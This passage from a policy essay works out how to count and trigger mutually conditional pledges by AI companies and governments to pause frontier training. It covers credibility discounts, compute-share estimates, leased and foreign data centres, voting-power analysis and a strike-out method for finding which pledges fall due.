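- qᵢ is its credibility discount, a number from 0 (ignore the pledge) to 1 (treat it like a law).

When S is 1, the second half of the bracket is zero, so the companies add nothing. No country can contribute more than its actual capacity, so the total can't exceed 100.

The *Paris Agreement* has a similar rule for the European Union, which joined alongside its member states. Under Article 21, a regional organisation's ratification "shall not be counted as additional to those deposited by its member States".

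The formula counts governments' pledges in full, although governments break promises too. A drafter could discount each state's pledges separately, but governments would then have to negotiate published scores for one another's honesty. A higher threshold allows for some broken state commitments and causes much less offence.

### A worked example

The weights here are invented. Country A has 60 of the world's 100 points, with 25 for company A1, 15 for A2, 10 for A3 and 10 for smaller developers. Country B has 30 points and the rest of the world has 10. The threshold is 75.

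Suppose A1, A2, A3 and the government of B join. Plain addition gives 25 + 15 + 10 + 30 = 80, so the pause starts even though 20 points of capacity remain unrestrained. With q at 0.5, the three companies contribute 25 points instead of 50, so the total is 55 and the pause doesn't start.

If country A's government then commits too, simple addition gives 80 + 60 = 140 percent of the world's capacity, which is impossible. The rule instead replaces the companies' 25 points with country A's full 60, for a total of 90.

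The absurd total does no harm in that case, because 90 points are enough to start the pause anyway. Double counting is dangerous when country B stays out. If only the government of A and its three companies join, plain addition gives 60 + 50 = 110, so the pause starts even though only 60 points of capacity stop and B keeps training. Under the rule, the total is 60 and the pause does not start.

### Setting the discount

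A company's q should be the share of its pledged capacity that a drafter expects to stay stopped. No company has yet been through a joint pause, so the evidence comes from less demanding promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments first made in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60 percent.

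On those figures, 0.5 looks a little harsh for a frontier developer, though many of the items cost little, such as paying outsiders who report security flaws. Protecting model weights from theft is more like a pause, because both are expensive and hard to observe. On that measure the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish their security arrangements.

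*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how companies' commitments changed when they rewrote their safety frameworks. In 12 revisions by seven developers, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. That percentage excludes commitments that stayed the same. Of all 536 commitments in the older versions, about 43 percent came out weaker and 57 percent stayed the same or grew stronger. Results varied widely between revisions. Anthropic's move to version 3 of its policy weakened 56 of 69 commitments, while Google DeepMind's latest revision weakened 6 of 39.

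Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and no human other than the author coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They also measure how often companies change their policies openly, which the model pledge slows by requiring notice, and provide little evidence of how often a company would train in secret.

Zhu also found that when companies published an account of a revision, it failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention counts. In nine cases, a company replaced a file with different text under the same address or version label. An inspector should therefore compare the current pledge with the signed copy every month rather than wait for the company to announce a change.

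Both studies suggest a figure of about 0.5, though the agreement is partly coincidence because they measure different things. A drafter could start at 0.5 and let companies earn a higher figure through steps that an outsider can check, such as the tested stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. One possible scale would give 0.2 for a signature alone, 0.5 once an inspector has access and has watched a test stop, and 0.8 once the company has also posted a large deposit under a contract that antitrust officials have cleared. These values are judgements, but a published scale spares the inspector from rating each chief executive's sincerity and gives a distrusted company a way to raise its figure.

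It also helps to check whether the choice of q matters before arguing about it. In the example, the total is 40 with q at 0.2, 55 at 0.5 and 70 at 0.8. None of these totals is enough to start the pause, which requires q to be at least 0.9. Even if every developer in country A signed, q would still have to be at least 0.75.

### When breaches come together

With q at 0.5, the example gives an average of 55 points, but real coverage is 80 if all three companies keep their pledges and 30 if they all break them.

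If q is instead 0.9, the total is exactly 75 and the pause starts. If each company decides independently, the chance that all three cheat and leave country B pausing alone is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If whatever makes one company cheat makes the others cheat too, the chance is one in ten. The formula gives 75 in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to country B's government.

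If one company breaches its pledge, others probably will too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI company weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Companies in one country also answer to the same government, which could press all of them to resume in the same week. Under the model pledge's exit clause, one unresolved breach can also end all the pledges.

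To guard against this, the inspector could also publish the coverage that would remain if every company pledge failed, which is 30 in the example. The agreement could require the main total to reach 75 and this lower figure to reach, say, 50.

### A cap, or no credit at all

A cap on the companies' combined contribution has much the same effect as a discount and is easier to explain. If companies can supply at most 25 of the 75 points, states must supply at least 50, and the pause can lose at most 25 points of counted coverage when the companies' pledges collapse. But with q at 1, A1 fills the whole cap on its own, so A2 and A3 add nothing to the total by signing and have less reason to sign.

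A stricter option sets q at 0 wherever the host government opposes the pause. The argument is that pledges are least reliable there, because the government can punish a company for pausing. But a government could then cancel its companies' pledges with a press statement, and the American policy of late 2026 would probably have cancelled those of every leading American developer. A drafter who wants this option should define opposition narrowly, as a law or formal order against taking part, and use a low q for anything milder.

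The table compares the totals in the example, where the threshold is 75.

| Rule | A1, A2, A3 and state B join | State A then joins too | State A and its three companies join without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 80: starts | 140: starts | 110: starts |
| The formula, q = 1 | 80: starts | 90: starts | 60 |
| The formula, q = 0.5 | 55 | 90: starts | 60 |
| The formula, q = 1, companies capped at 25 | 55 | 90: starts | 60 |
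| The formula, q = 0 | 30 | 90: starts | 60 |

### Measuring real weights

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
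| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The last column is simple division and leaves out every other developer, including the Chinese ones, but it still shows how uncertain the weights are. If the other four estimates are right, Google DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 18 to 36 percent. That 18-point range is larger than company A2's entire weight in the example. An inspector with access to company records could narrow it. Until that happens, a drafter should require the total to pass the threshold with each signatory counted at the low end of its range.

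Counting owners instead of users gives a very different tally. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total and three times what its own frontier lab uses. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's signature would add almost nothing to a tally of owners, while the signature of Oracle, which mainly rents its AI chips to others, would add a substantial amount.

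The drafter also has to define the total against which the percentages are measured. Google's quarter share implies a world total of around 20 million H100 equivalents, and the five developers in the table were using about 6 million. If the threshold were 75 percent of all AI computing power, all five could sign and still supply only about 30 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* makes the same point. The tally should therefore measure frontier developers' capacity. The inspector would still need to watch the rest, because a cloud company could rent some of it to a developer outside the pause.

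Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, which the model pledge allows. Counting those machines still makes sense because OpenAI could switch many of them to training. The exception is computing power that a cloud company uses to sell a developer's models to its own customers. The developer may be unable to move those machines to research, in which case its promise not to train on them adds nothing. Epoch AI thinks the treatment of such machines could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

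### When the owner and the user are different companies

Either the user or the owner of a rented computer can stop a training run, the user by ending the job and the owner by cutting off access. But it takes both to keep the machine out of use. If the user stops and gives up its lease, the owner can rent the machine to a competitor, and if the owner cuts the user off, the user can look for another supplier.

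Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, the parent of its competitor SpaceXAI, shows how quickly computing capacity could move between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while SpaceXAI kept training on Colossus 2 (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Even if each chip counts as only one H100, they equal nearly a fifth of the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

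According to SpaceX's stock market listing filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Elon Musk later described it as a 180-day lease with a right to cancel on 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX "might need it back at some point".

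The model pledge requires a company to give 120 days' notice before leaving during a pause. If Anthropic had signed it and SpaceX hadn't, SpaceX could take back the machines Anthropic was using a month before Anthropic could leave, and train Grok on them. The capacity Anthropic had pledged would then be back in use, even though Anthropic had kept its promise.

Musk has also claimed a right to reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) noted that this condition wasn't in the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm. An inspector shouldn't count such a right as a pause commitment, since it would allow the owner to stop a run but not require the owner to do so.

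A workable rule credits the user and asks the owner for a supporting promise:

The inspector will credit each unit of computing power to the developer that decides which jobs run on it. If another company owns the unit and could take it back during the pause, the inspector will count it only if the owner has promised not to use it for restricted training or let anyone else do so.

This also prevents double counting between companies. Similarly, Epoch AI's total for Google DeepMind already excludes the machines that Google rents to Anthropic.

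### Data centres abroad

The formula assumes that each machine has one host government. But American cloud companies often build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on machines rented from an American cloud company. China may have power over the developer, Malaysia over the building, and the United States over the cloud company.

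Assigning every machine to its company's home country would be simple but wrong where the home government's law stops at the border. Assigning it to the country where it stands would give Malaysia credit for capacity that the Chinese developer could move elsewhere within weeks by renting from someone else. A better method is to start from the machine. The inspector lists every commitment that would stop frontier training on it, takes the most credible one and ignores the rest:

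C = Σᵤ ( wᵤ × the highest q of any commitment that covers u )

Here u is a unit of computing power, wᵤ is its share of the world's frontier capacity, and a state commitment has a q of 1. A unit that no commitment covers gets 0. If every machine has one host, this gives the same total as the first formula.

In the Malaysian case, China's commitment would count if China's law forbids Chinese developers to train abroad as well as at home, and Malaysia's would then add nothing. If only the developer had pledged, the machines would count at the developer's q, provided the American owner had made the supporting promise. The method needs a register of who owns each data centre, who uses it and where it is. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't cover location, so the inspector would have to collect some of this information from the companies.

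### When to measure

The Paris Agreement fixed each country's share of emissions using the latest figures available when governments adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) was still using emissions from 1990 when it took effect in February 2005. Old figures are tolerable for emissions, which change by a few percent a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

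The inspector should update the weights about every three months. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a company could build an entire new one between annual counts.

Updates should continue during the pause. Gan assumes in his model that computing power doubles every six months. If developers outside the pause grew at that rate while the signatories stopped buying chips, an 80–20 split would become 80–40 in six months, and coverage would fall to 67 percent without anyone breaking a promise. That would end an agreement that lapses when coverage stays below 70 percent. Signatories therefore have a reason to keep buying chips that they have promised not to train on. A drafter could avoid this by letting the signatories vote on whether to continue the pause when coverage falls because of growth outside it rather than a departure.

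### Counting decisive votes

A company's weight can be a poor guide to its bargaining power. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf examined the board of Nassau County, New York, where six supervisors had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass anything. Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass a measure together. The supervisor with 21 votes could never change a result, because even with the support of one supervisor with 31 votes and both supervisors with 2, the total was only 56.

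Banzhaf's method is to list every combination that reaches the threshold and count how often each member is decisive, meaning that the combination would fall short without it. In the earlier example, if q is 1, the threshold is lowered to 60, and the government of A won't join, three combinations are large enough.

| Combination | Total | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 70 | A1, A2, B |
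| A1, A3, B | 65 | A1, A3, B |
| A1, A2, A3, B | 80 | A1, B |

A1 and B are decisive in all three, and A2 and A3 in one each. Company A1 therefore has as much power over the start of the pause as the government of B, even though B has more capacity and is binding a whole country. A2 has 50% more capacity than A3 but no more power. At a threshold of 75, all four are needed, so they have equal power.

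If the government of A can also join, with the threshold at 75 and q still at 1, nine combinations are large enough. B is decisive in all nine and the government of A in seven. Each company is decisive in only one, the combination where all three companies join B and the government of A stays out.

If q then falls to 0.5, that last combination comes to 55 points and fails. Halving the companies' weight has removed all their power. Like the supervisor with 21 votes, they would have a weight that never affects the outcome. A company's lawyers would quickly notice this and might reasonably ask why the company should sign.

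The count treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic when rivals tend to move together. It is still easy to run on any draft, and it can reveal side effects of a proposed fix. In the example, lowering the threshold to 55 would make the companies' discounted pledges matter again. But the government of A has 60 points and could then start the pause alone, so the text would also have to name B as a required party.

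## Working out which pledges fall due when each depends on the others

The coverage formula starts from a list of pledges in force, which is hard to draw up when every pledge depends on the others. Suppose companies A1, A2 and A3 and the government of country B have all signed, each on condition that enough of the others act. If a clerk asks each one whether it is pausing, A1 will say it is waiting for B, and B will say it is waiting for A1. The clerk will count nobody, although all four are willing to stop together.

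The capacities below come from the earlier example, and each pledge counts at full weight. A pledge's required total is the share of the world's frontier capacity that the acting signatories, including the one making the pledge, must hold before it binds.

| Signatory | Capacity | Required total |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 25 | 75 |
| A2 | 15 | 60 |
| A3 | 10 | 50 |
| Government of B | 30 | 75 |

### Start with everyone and strike out

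An inspector can solve the problem by counting in the opposite direction:

1. Assume that every signatory acts, and add up their capacity.
2. Strike out each signatory whose required total is above that sum.
3. Add up the capacity of those left and go back to step 2. Stop when a round strikes out nobody.

Here the first sum is 80, which is enough for all four, so all four pledges fall due together.

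If A3 refuses to sign, the first sum is 70. A1 and B need 75, so the inspector strikes them out. That leaves A2 with 15 points, below the 60 it needs, so the next round removes A2 and no pledge falls due. A3 has a tenth of the world's capacity, but its refusal releases signatories with seven tenths of it, because two of them set thresholds five points above the first sum.

If A1 and B had required a total of 70 points, they and A2 would have met one another's conditions without A3. Their 70 points would still fall short of a treaty threshold of 75, so the drafter has to decide whether the pledges bind on their own or only as part of the treaty. In the first case, those three must stop before the treaty takes effect. In the second, the treaty's threshold overrides every lower figure, and A2 and A3 gain nothing by being flexible. Each pledge should also specify whether its required total means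 full capacity or capacity after the credibility discount.

This method can't miss a workable group, meaning a set of signatories whose conditions would all hold if they alone acted. In the first round the inspector counts every member of such a group, and perhaps other signatories too, so the total is at least as large as the members need and the inspector strikes none of them out. The same is true in every later round, so every workable group is still on the list at the end. The final list is itself workable, because the inspector stops only when every remaining condition holds, so it is the largest workable group.

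The argument fails if adding participants can stop a condition from being met. Suppose A2 promised to stop only if a certain rival stayed out of the deal. The inspector might strike out A2 in the first round because of that rival, then strike out the rival in the second, when A2's condition would be met. Drafters should refuse such conditions.

The agreement also has to name the method, because a company that regretted signing could defend the clerk's answer. If nobody acts, nobody's condition holds, and every signatory is keeping its word. A short clause settles the matter:

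The inspector will decide which pledges are in force by first assuming that every signatory acts on its pledge. The inspector will then remove each signatory whose condition is unmet and repeat the check with those left until every remaining condition is met. The remaining pledges take effect together.

### When counting up from nobody works

The clerk's method works if somebody will go first whatever the others do, somebody else will follow one person, and so on without a gap. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot regardless, one will join if one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows,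 even though the other 99 people are the same as before.

Striking out gives a very different answer for that second crowd. If all 100 people riot, each sees 99 others rioting, which meets everyone's threshold, so nobody drops out. Frontier developers are in a worse position than Granovetter's second crowd because none has promised a long pause regardless of what the others do.

Diplomats have faced the same problem. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, seven leading industrial countries agreed a package of economic concessions after long preparation. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) reconstructs the main ones as a set of separate promises, six of which form a ring:

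- The United States would cut its oil imports if France cut tariffs.
- France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its economic growth.
- Germany would raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs.
- Britain would cut tariffs if Japan raised its growth and reduced its trade surplus.
- Japan would raise its growth if Canada did.
- Canada would raise its growth if the United States cut its oil imports and reduced inflation.

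The other two promises, an American one to reduce inflation and a Japanese one to reduce the trade surplus, had no conditions. A clerk who starts with none and adds each promise whose conditions are already met would count only those two, while a clerk who starts with all eight and removes any whose conditions are unmet would keep them all. The ring of six conditional promises is also fragile, because if one country breaks its promise, the other five are free to break theirs.

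### Waiting for signatures or for a stop

The method produces a list of signatories who could stop together. Whether they then do so depends on what each pledge is waiting for.

Each U.S. state that joins the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact passes a law giving its presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. These laws take effect only once member states hold a majority of electors, 270 out of 538. A state's electors count toward the 270 once it has passed the law, even though the law is not yet in effect, so no state has to give up control of its electors first and hope that others follow.

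Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose the same approach for emissions. In their example, country A passes a law promising to cut one tonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law promising to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four pledges add up to 34 billion, so all four laws bind at once, without a treaty or another vote. If A repealed its law, the other three pledges would total only 24 billion, and none of their laws would bind.

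If each company pledges to stop training only once the others have verifiably stopped, they can all end up waiting forever. This is why clause 3 of the model pledge counts signatures rather than verified stops. Better inspection doesn't help, because inspectors would correctly report that every company is still training.

A common start date solves this. In the model pledge, the list of signatories determines which companies must stop, and they all stop at the time set in the agreement. Whether any of them may leave afterwards depends on the results of verification. A company that insists on proof that the others have stopped still gets it, but only after it has stopped too.

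An honest company risks losing ground to rivals that keep training between the start date and the inspector's first report. Drafters can reduce this risk by having every company stop in stages, for example by shutting down a quarter of its training each week, with an inspection before each further step. If one company ignored the first step, the others would have given up only a quarter of their training for a week before they found out. The drawback is that three quarters of training continues in the first week, which would make staging a poor choice if the signatories were stopping because of an emergency.

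### How one absent developer can cancel everything

One vaguely worded pledge can prevent precisely worded ones from falling due. Suppose A1 replaces its figure of 75 with "if all competitors stop". Smaller developers in country A and developers in the rest of the world hold 20 points between them and haven't signed, so the inspector strikes out A1 in the first round. The remaining pledges total 55 points, which is too few for A2 and B. A3 needs only 50 and survives that round, but it is then left with only its own 10 points and fails in the next.

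"At or near the frontier" leaves room for the same excuse, though it sounds more reasonable. Estimates of the Chinese lag run from four to eight months, so if "near" means within six, a company could cite a low estimate to argue that Chinese developers must stop first, and a high one to argue that they don't count. It could also wait for a newcomer. A start-up that released a strong model the week before the pause would arguably be near the frontier, and its refusal to join would release every company whose pledge used the phrase.

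A percentage of capacity avoids both problems because the absence of one small developer lowers the total only slightly. If a newcomer that hasn't pledged builds up 4 percent of the world's frontier capacity, coverage of 80 percent falls to about 77. Some signatories will still insist on naming particular rivals, which the model pledge allows. Each developer named gets a veto, whatever its size, so the list should be short and change only if the signatories agree.

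Heitzig and colleagues observe that very few national climate plans under the Paris Agreement depend on what other countries do, and that most of those few are so vague, or so hard to compare, that their conditions have little effect. They add that a country passing a conditional law later has a reason to use the same units as earlier laws, since otherwise nobody can match its offer to theirs. If A1 counted chips and B counted megawatts, an inspector would first have to convert one into the other, and the two signatories would probably disagree about how.

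### Asking for too much

Economists have studied conditional contributions for decades, mostly as a way to pay for things that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, give the example of a streetlight that costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. A collector takes whatever they offer, builds the light if the offers cover the cost, and otherwise refunds the money. Offers of 0.5 each would pay for the light. But if both offer nothing, neither can do better by changing only their own offer, because paying the whole cost is worse than having no light.

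Bagnoli and Lipman think sensible neighbours would avoid that outcome. Nobody should offer more than the 0.6 the light is worth to them, so an offer below 0.4 can never help get it built. A larger offer might, and the money is refunded if the light isn't built. On this reasoning, they prove that the neighbours will get their light whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

The proof assumes that each neighbour knows exactly what the light is worth to the other. AI companies know much less about what a rival would accept. A1 might be willing to stop at 70 but write 75 into its pledge in the hope of forcing A3 to join. If A3 refuses anyway, the higher threshold keeps A1's pledge from falling due, even though A1 wanted the pause.

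Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, lets each participant make two offers at once, so it can propose a more ambitious arrangement without risking the existing one. The same idea could help A1. Suppose A1, A2 and B each promise to pause for twelve months at their original figures, and add a second offer to pause for six months if the total reaches 70. When A3 refuses, the inspector moves A1 and B down to their second offers instead of striking them out. That leaves only A2's 15 points at twelve months, so A2 moves down too. The three second offers total 70 points, which meets their condition, so all three pause for six months.

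In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the "dominant assurance contract", in which an organiser promises to pay everyone who signs if too few people sign. Someone who expects an ordinary assurance contract to fail gains nothing by signing it. The promised payment gives that person a reason to sign, and if enough people sign, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays nothing.

A foundation could try this with AI companies by promising each signatory $50 million if the pause hadn't started within two years. But the offer would attract companies that were sure they would never have to stop. It would do little to persuade a company that expected the others to reach the threshold without its pledge, since that company would do best to stay out and keep training while they paused. Offering competitors money to sign an agreement restricting output would also help an antitrust plaintiff.

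Most of this theory assumes that a promise binds once its condition holds. Heitzig and colleagues say that without this assumption their scheme would need monitoring and penalties like any treaty, and their simulations assumed full compliance. The inspector's list identifies the companies whose pledges have fallen due, but those companies can still break them.

### What happens in experiments

Most people seem willing to make conditional promises of this kind. The experimental economists Li and Noussair describe cooperating if and only if others do as the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. It is harder to say whether stating the condition formally gets people to cooperate more than they would anyway.

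Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested this with 195 people, mostly students, in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and either kept them or put them into a group project, which paid each of the five players 0.6 points for every point put in. Each player ended the round with 30 points if everybody contributed and 10 if nobody did. A player who contributed alone ended with 6.

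In some groups, players could only contribute or refuse. In the others, a player could make their contribution conditional on at least a chosen number of other players contributing. A computer then picked the outcome with the largest contributions that met everyone's condition. Striking out pledges with unmet conditions would give the same result. If all five players required four others to contribute, all five contributed, although the conditions would also have been met if nobody had. If three players required two others, one required four and one refused, only the first three contributed.

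Groups that could set conditions contributed significantly more. They did so both when everybody knew what the project was worth to the others and when each player had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from it and only that player knew the outcome. Most of the difference appeared in the last ten of the 20 rounds, so the players apparently needed practice. Companies won't get 20 attempts at a pause, but an inspector could run the count every month before a pause starts, publish the result, and let signatories revise their figures.

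Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment in which a similar scheme worked for groups of up to 15, more than the number of frontier developers. He also helped run a fundraiser for Ukraine in which people promised to give X euros if at least X people promised at least that much. Fifty people promising €50 each would raise €2,500. The campaign collected more than €60,000, though he describes it as small in scale. Donors who give €50 risk much less than a company that stops training, and the students in Reischmann's experiment, who earned about €11.55 each, risked even less.

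Detemple and Kosfeld report a less encouraging result in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*. They put people into groups of four, eight or twelve and asked who would bind themselves to contribute. The volunteers learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to go ahead, and any one of them could block it. Groups of four sometimes succeeded, but groups of eight and twelve almost never did.

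In the experiment, if 11 of the 12 people bound themselves, each of the 11 would earn 21 points instead of the 10 they would get if nobody contributed, so the payoffs don't explain the failures. But the one who stayed out would earn 32, and although most volunteers were willing to accept that, a few were not. The more volunteers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will object. If one person in ten objects, for example, three volunteers have a 73 percent chance of agreeing unanimously and eleven have a 31 percent chance.

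A drafter should therefore avoid a final vote after the count. Under the strike-out method, a signatory who dislikes the result has already stated its terms, and its departure stops the others from going ahead only if they needed its capacity to reach the threshold. But the players who voted no gave up money because somebody else would get more. A company has a stronger reason to refuse, since falling behind the one developer that stayed out could put it out of business.

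### A pledge for individual researchers

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a pledge in which each researcher who signs would stop working on more capable AI for K months if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs internationally" signed too. The proposal does not specify N or K. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

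Because the trigger applies to each company separately, the company with the fewest signatories determines whether any pledge falls due. If N is 100, six labs have 300 signatories each, and the seventh has 99, all 1,899 signatories keep working. Such a strict rule makes sense because a walkout at only some labs would help the others catch up or pull ahead. One commenter on the proposal expected the developers he trusted least to be only two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI.

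A single value of N also treats large and small companies alike. A hundred people might be most of the researchers at a small lab but would hardly slow down Google. Setting N as a percentage of each lab's research staff would be fairer, though harder for outsiders to check.

The strictest part of the trigger may also depend on the people least able to sign. Researchers at Chinese labs could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. Many researchers in the United States hold H-1B visas and would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they were dismissed. With the strike-out method, the organisers would not have to decide for everyone whether to go ahead without the Chinese labs. Each researcher could list the labs that had to take part. If the Chinese labs fell short, researchers who required all seven labs would drop out of the count. Those who required only the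 five American labs could still go ahead, as long as enough of them had signed at each of the five.

To protect signatories, a website would verify where they worked but keep their names secret until the trigger was met. It would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the labs, and people could revoke their pledges if they changed jobs. Verification is the weak point because, according to the proposal, there is probably no way to confirm a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out.

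Companies could get some of this secrecy by giving their required totals to the inspector in confidence. A3 would then not know that its refusal would prevent the pause, so it would find it harder to demand concessions in return for signing. But a secret pledge can't encourage other companies to sign, and a publicly traded company might have to disclose it anyway.
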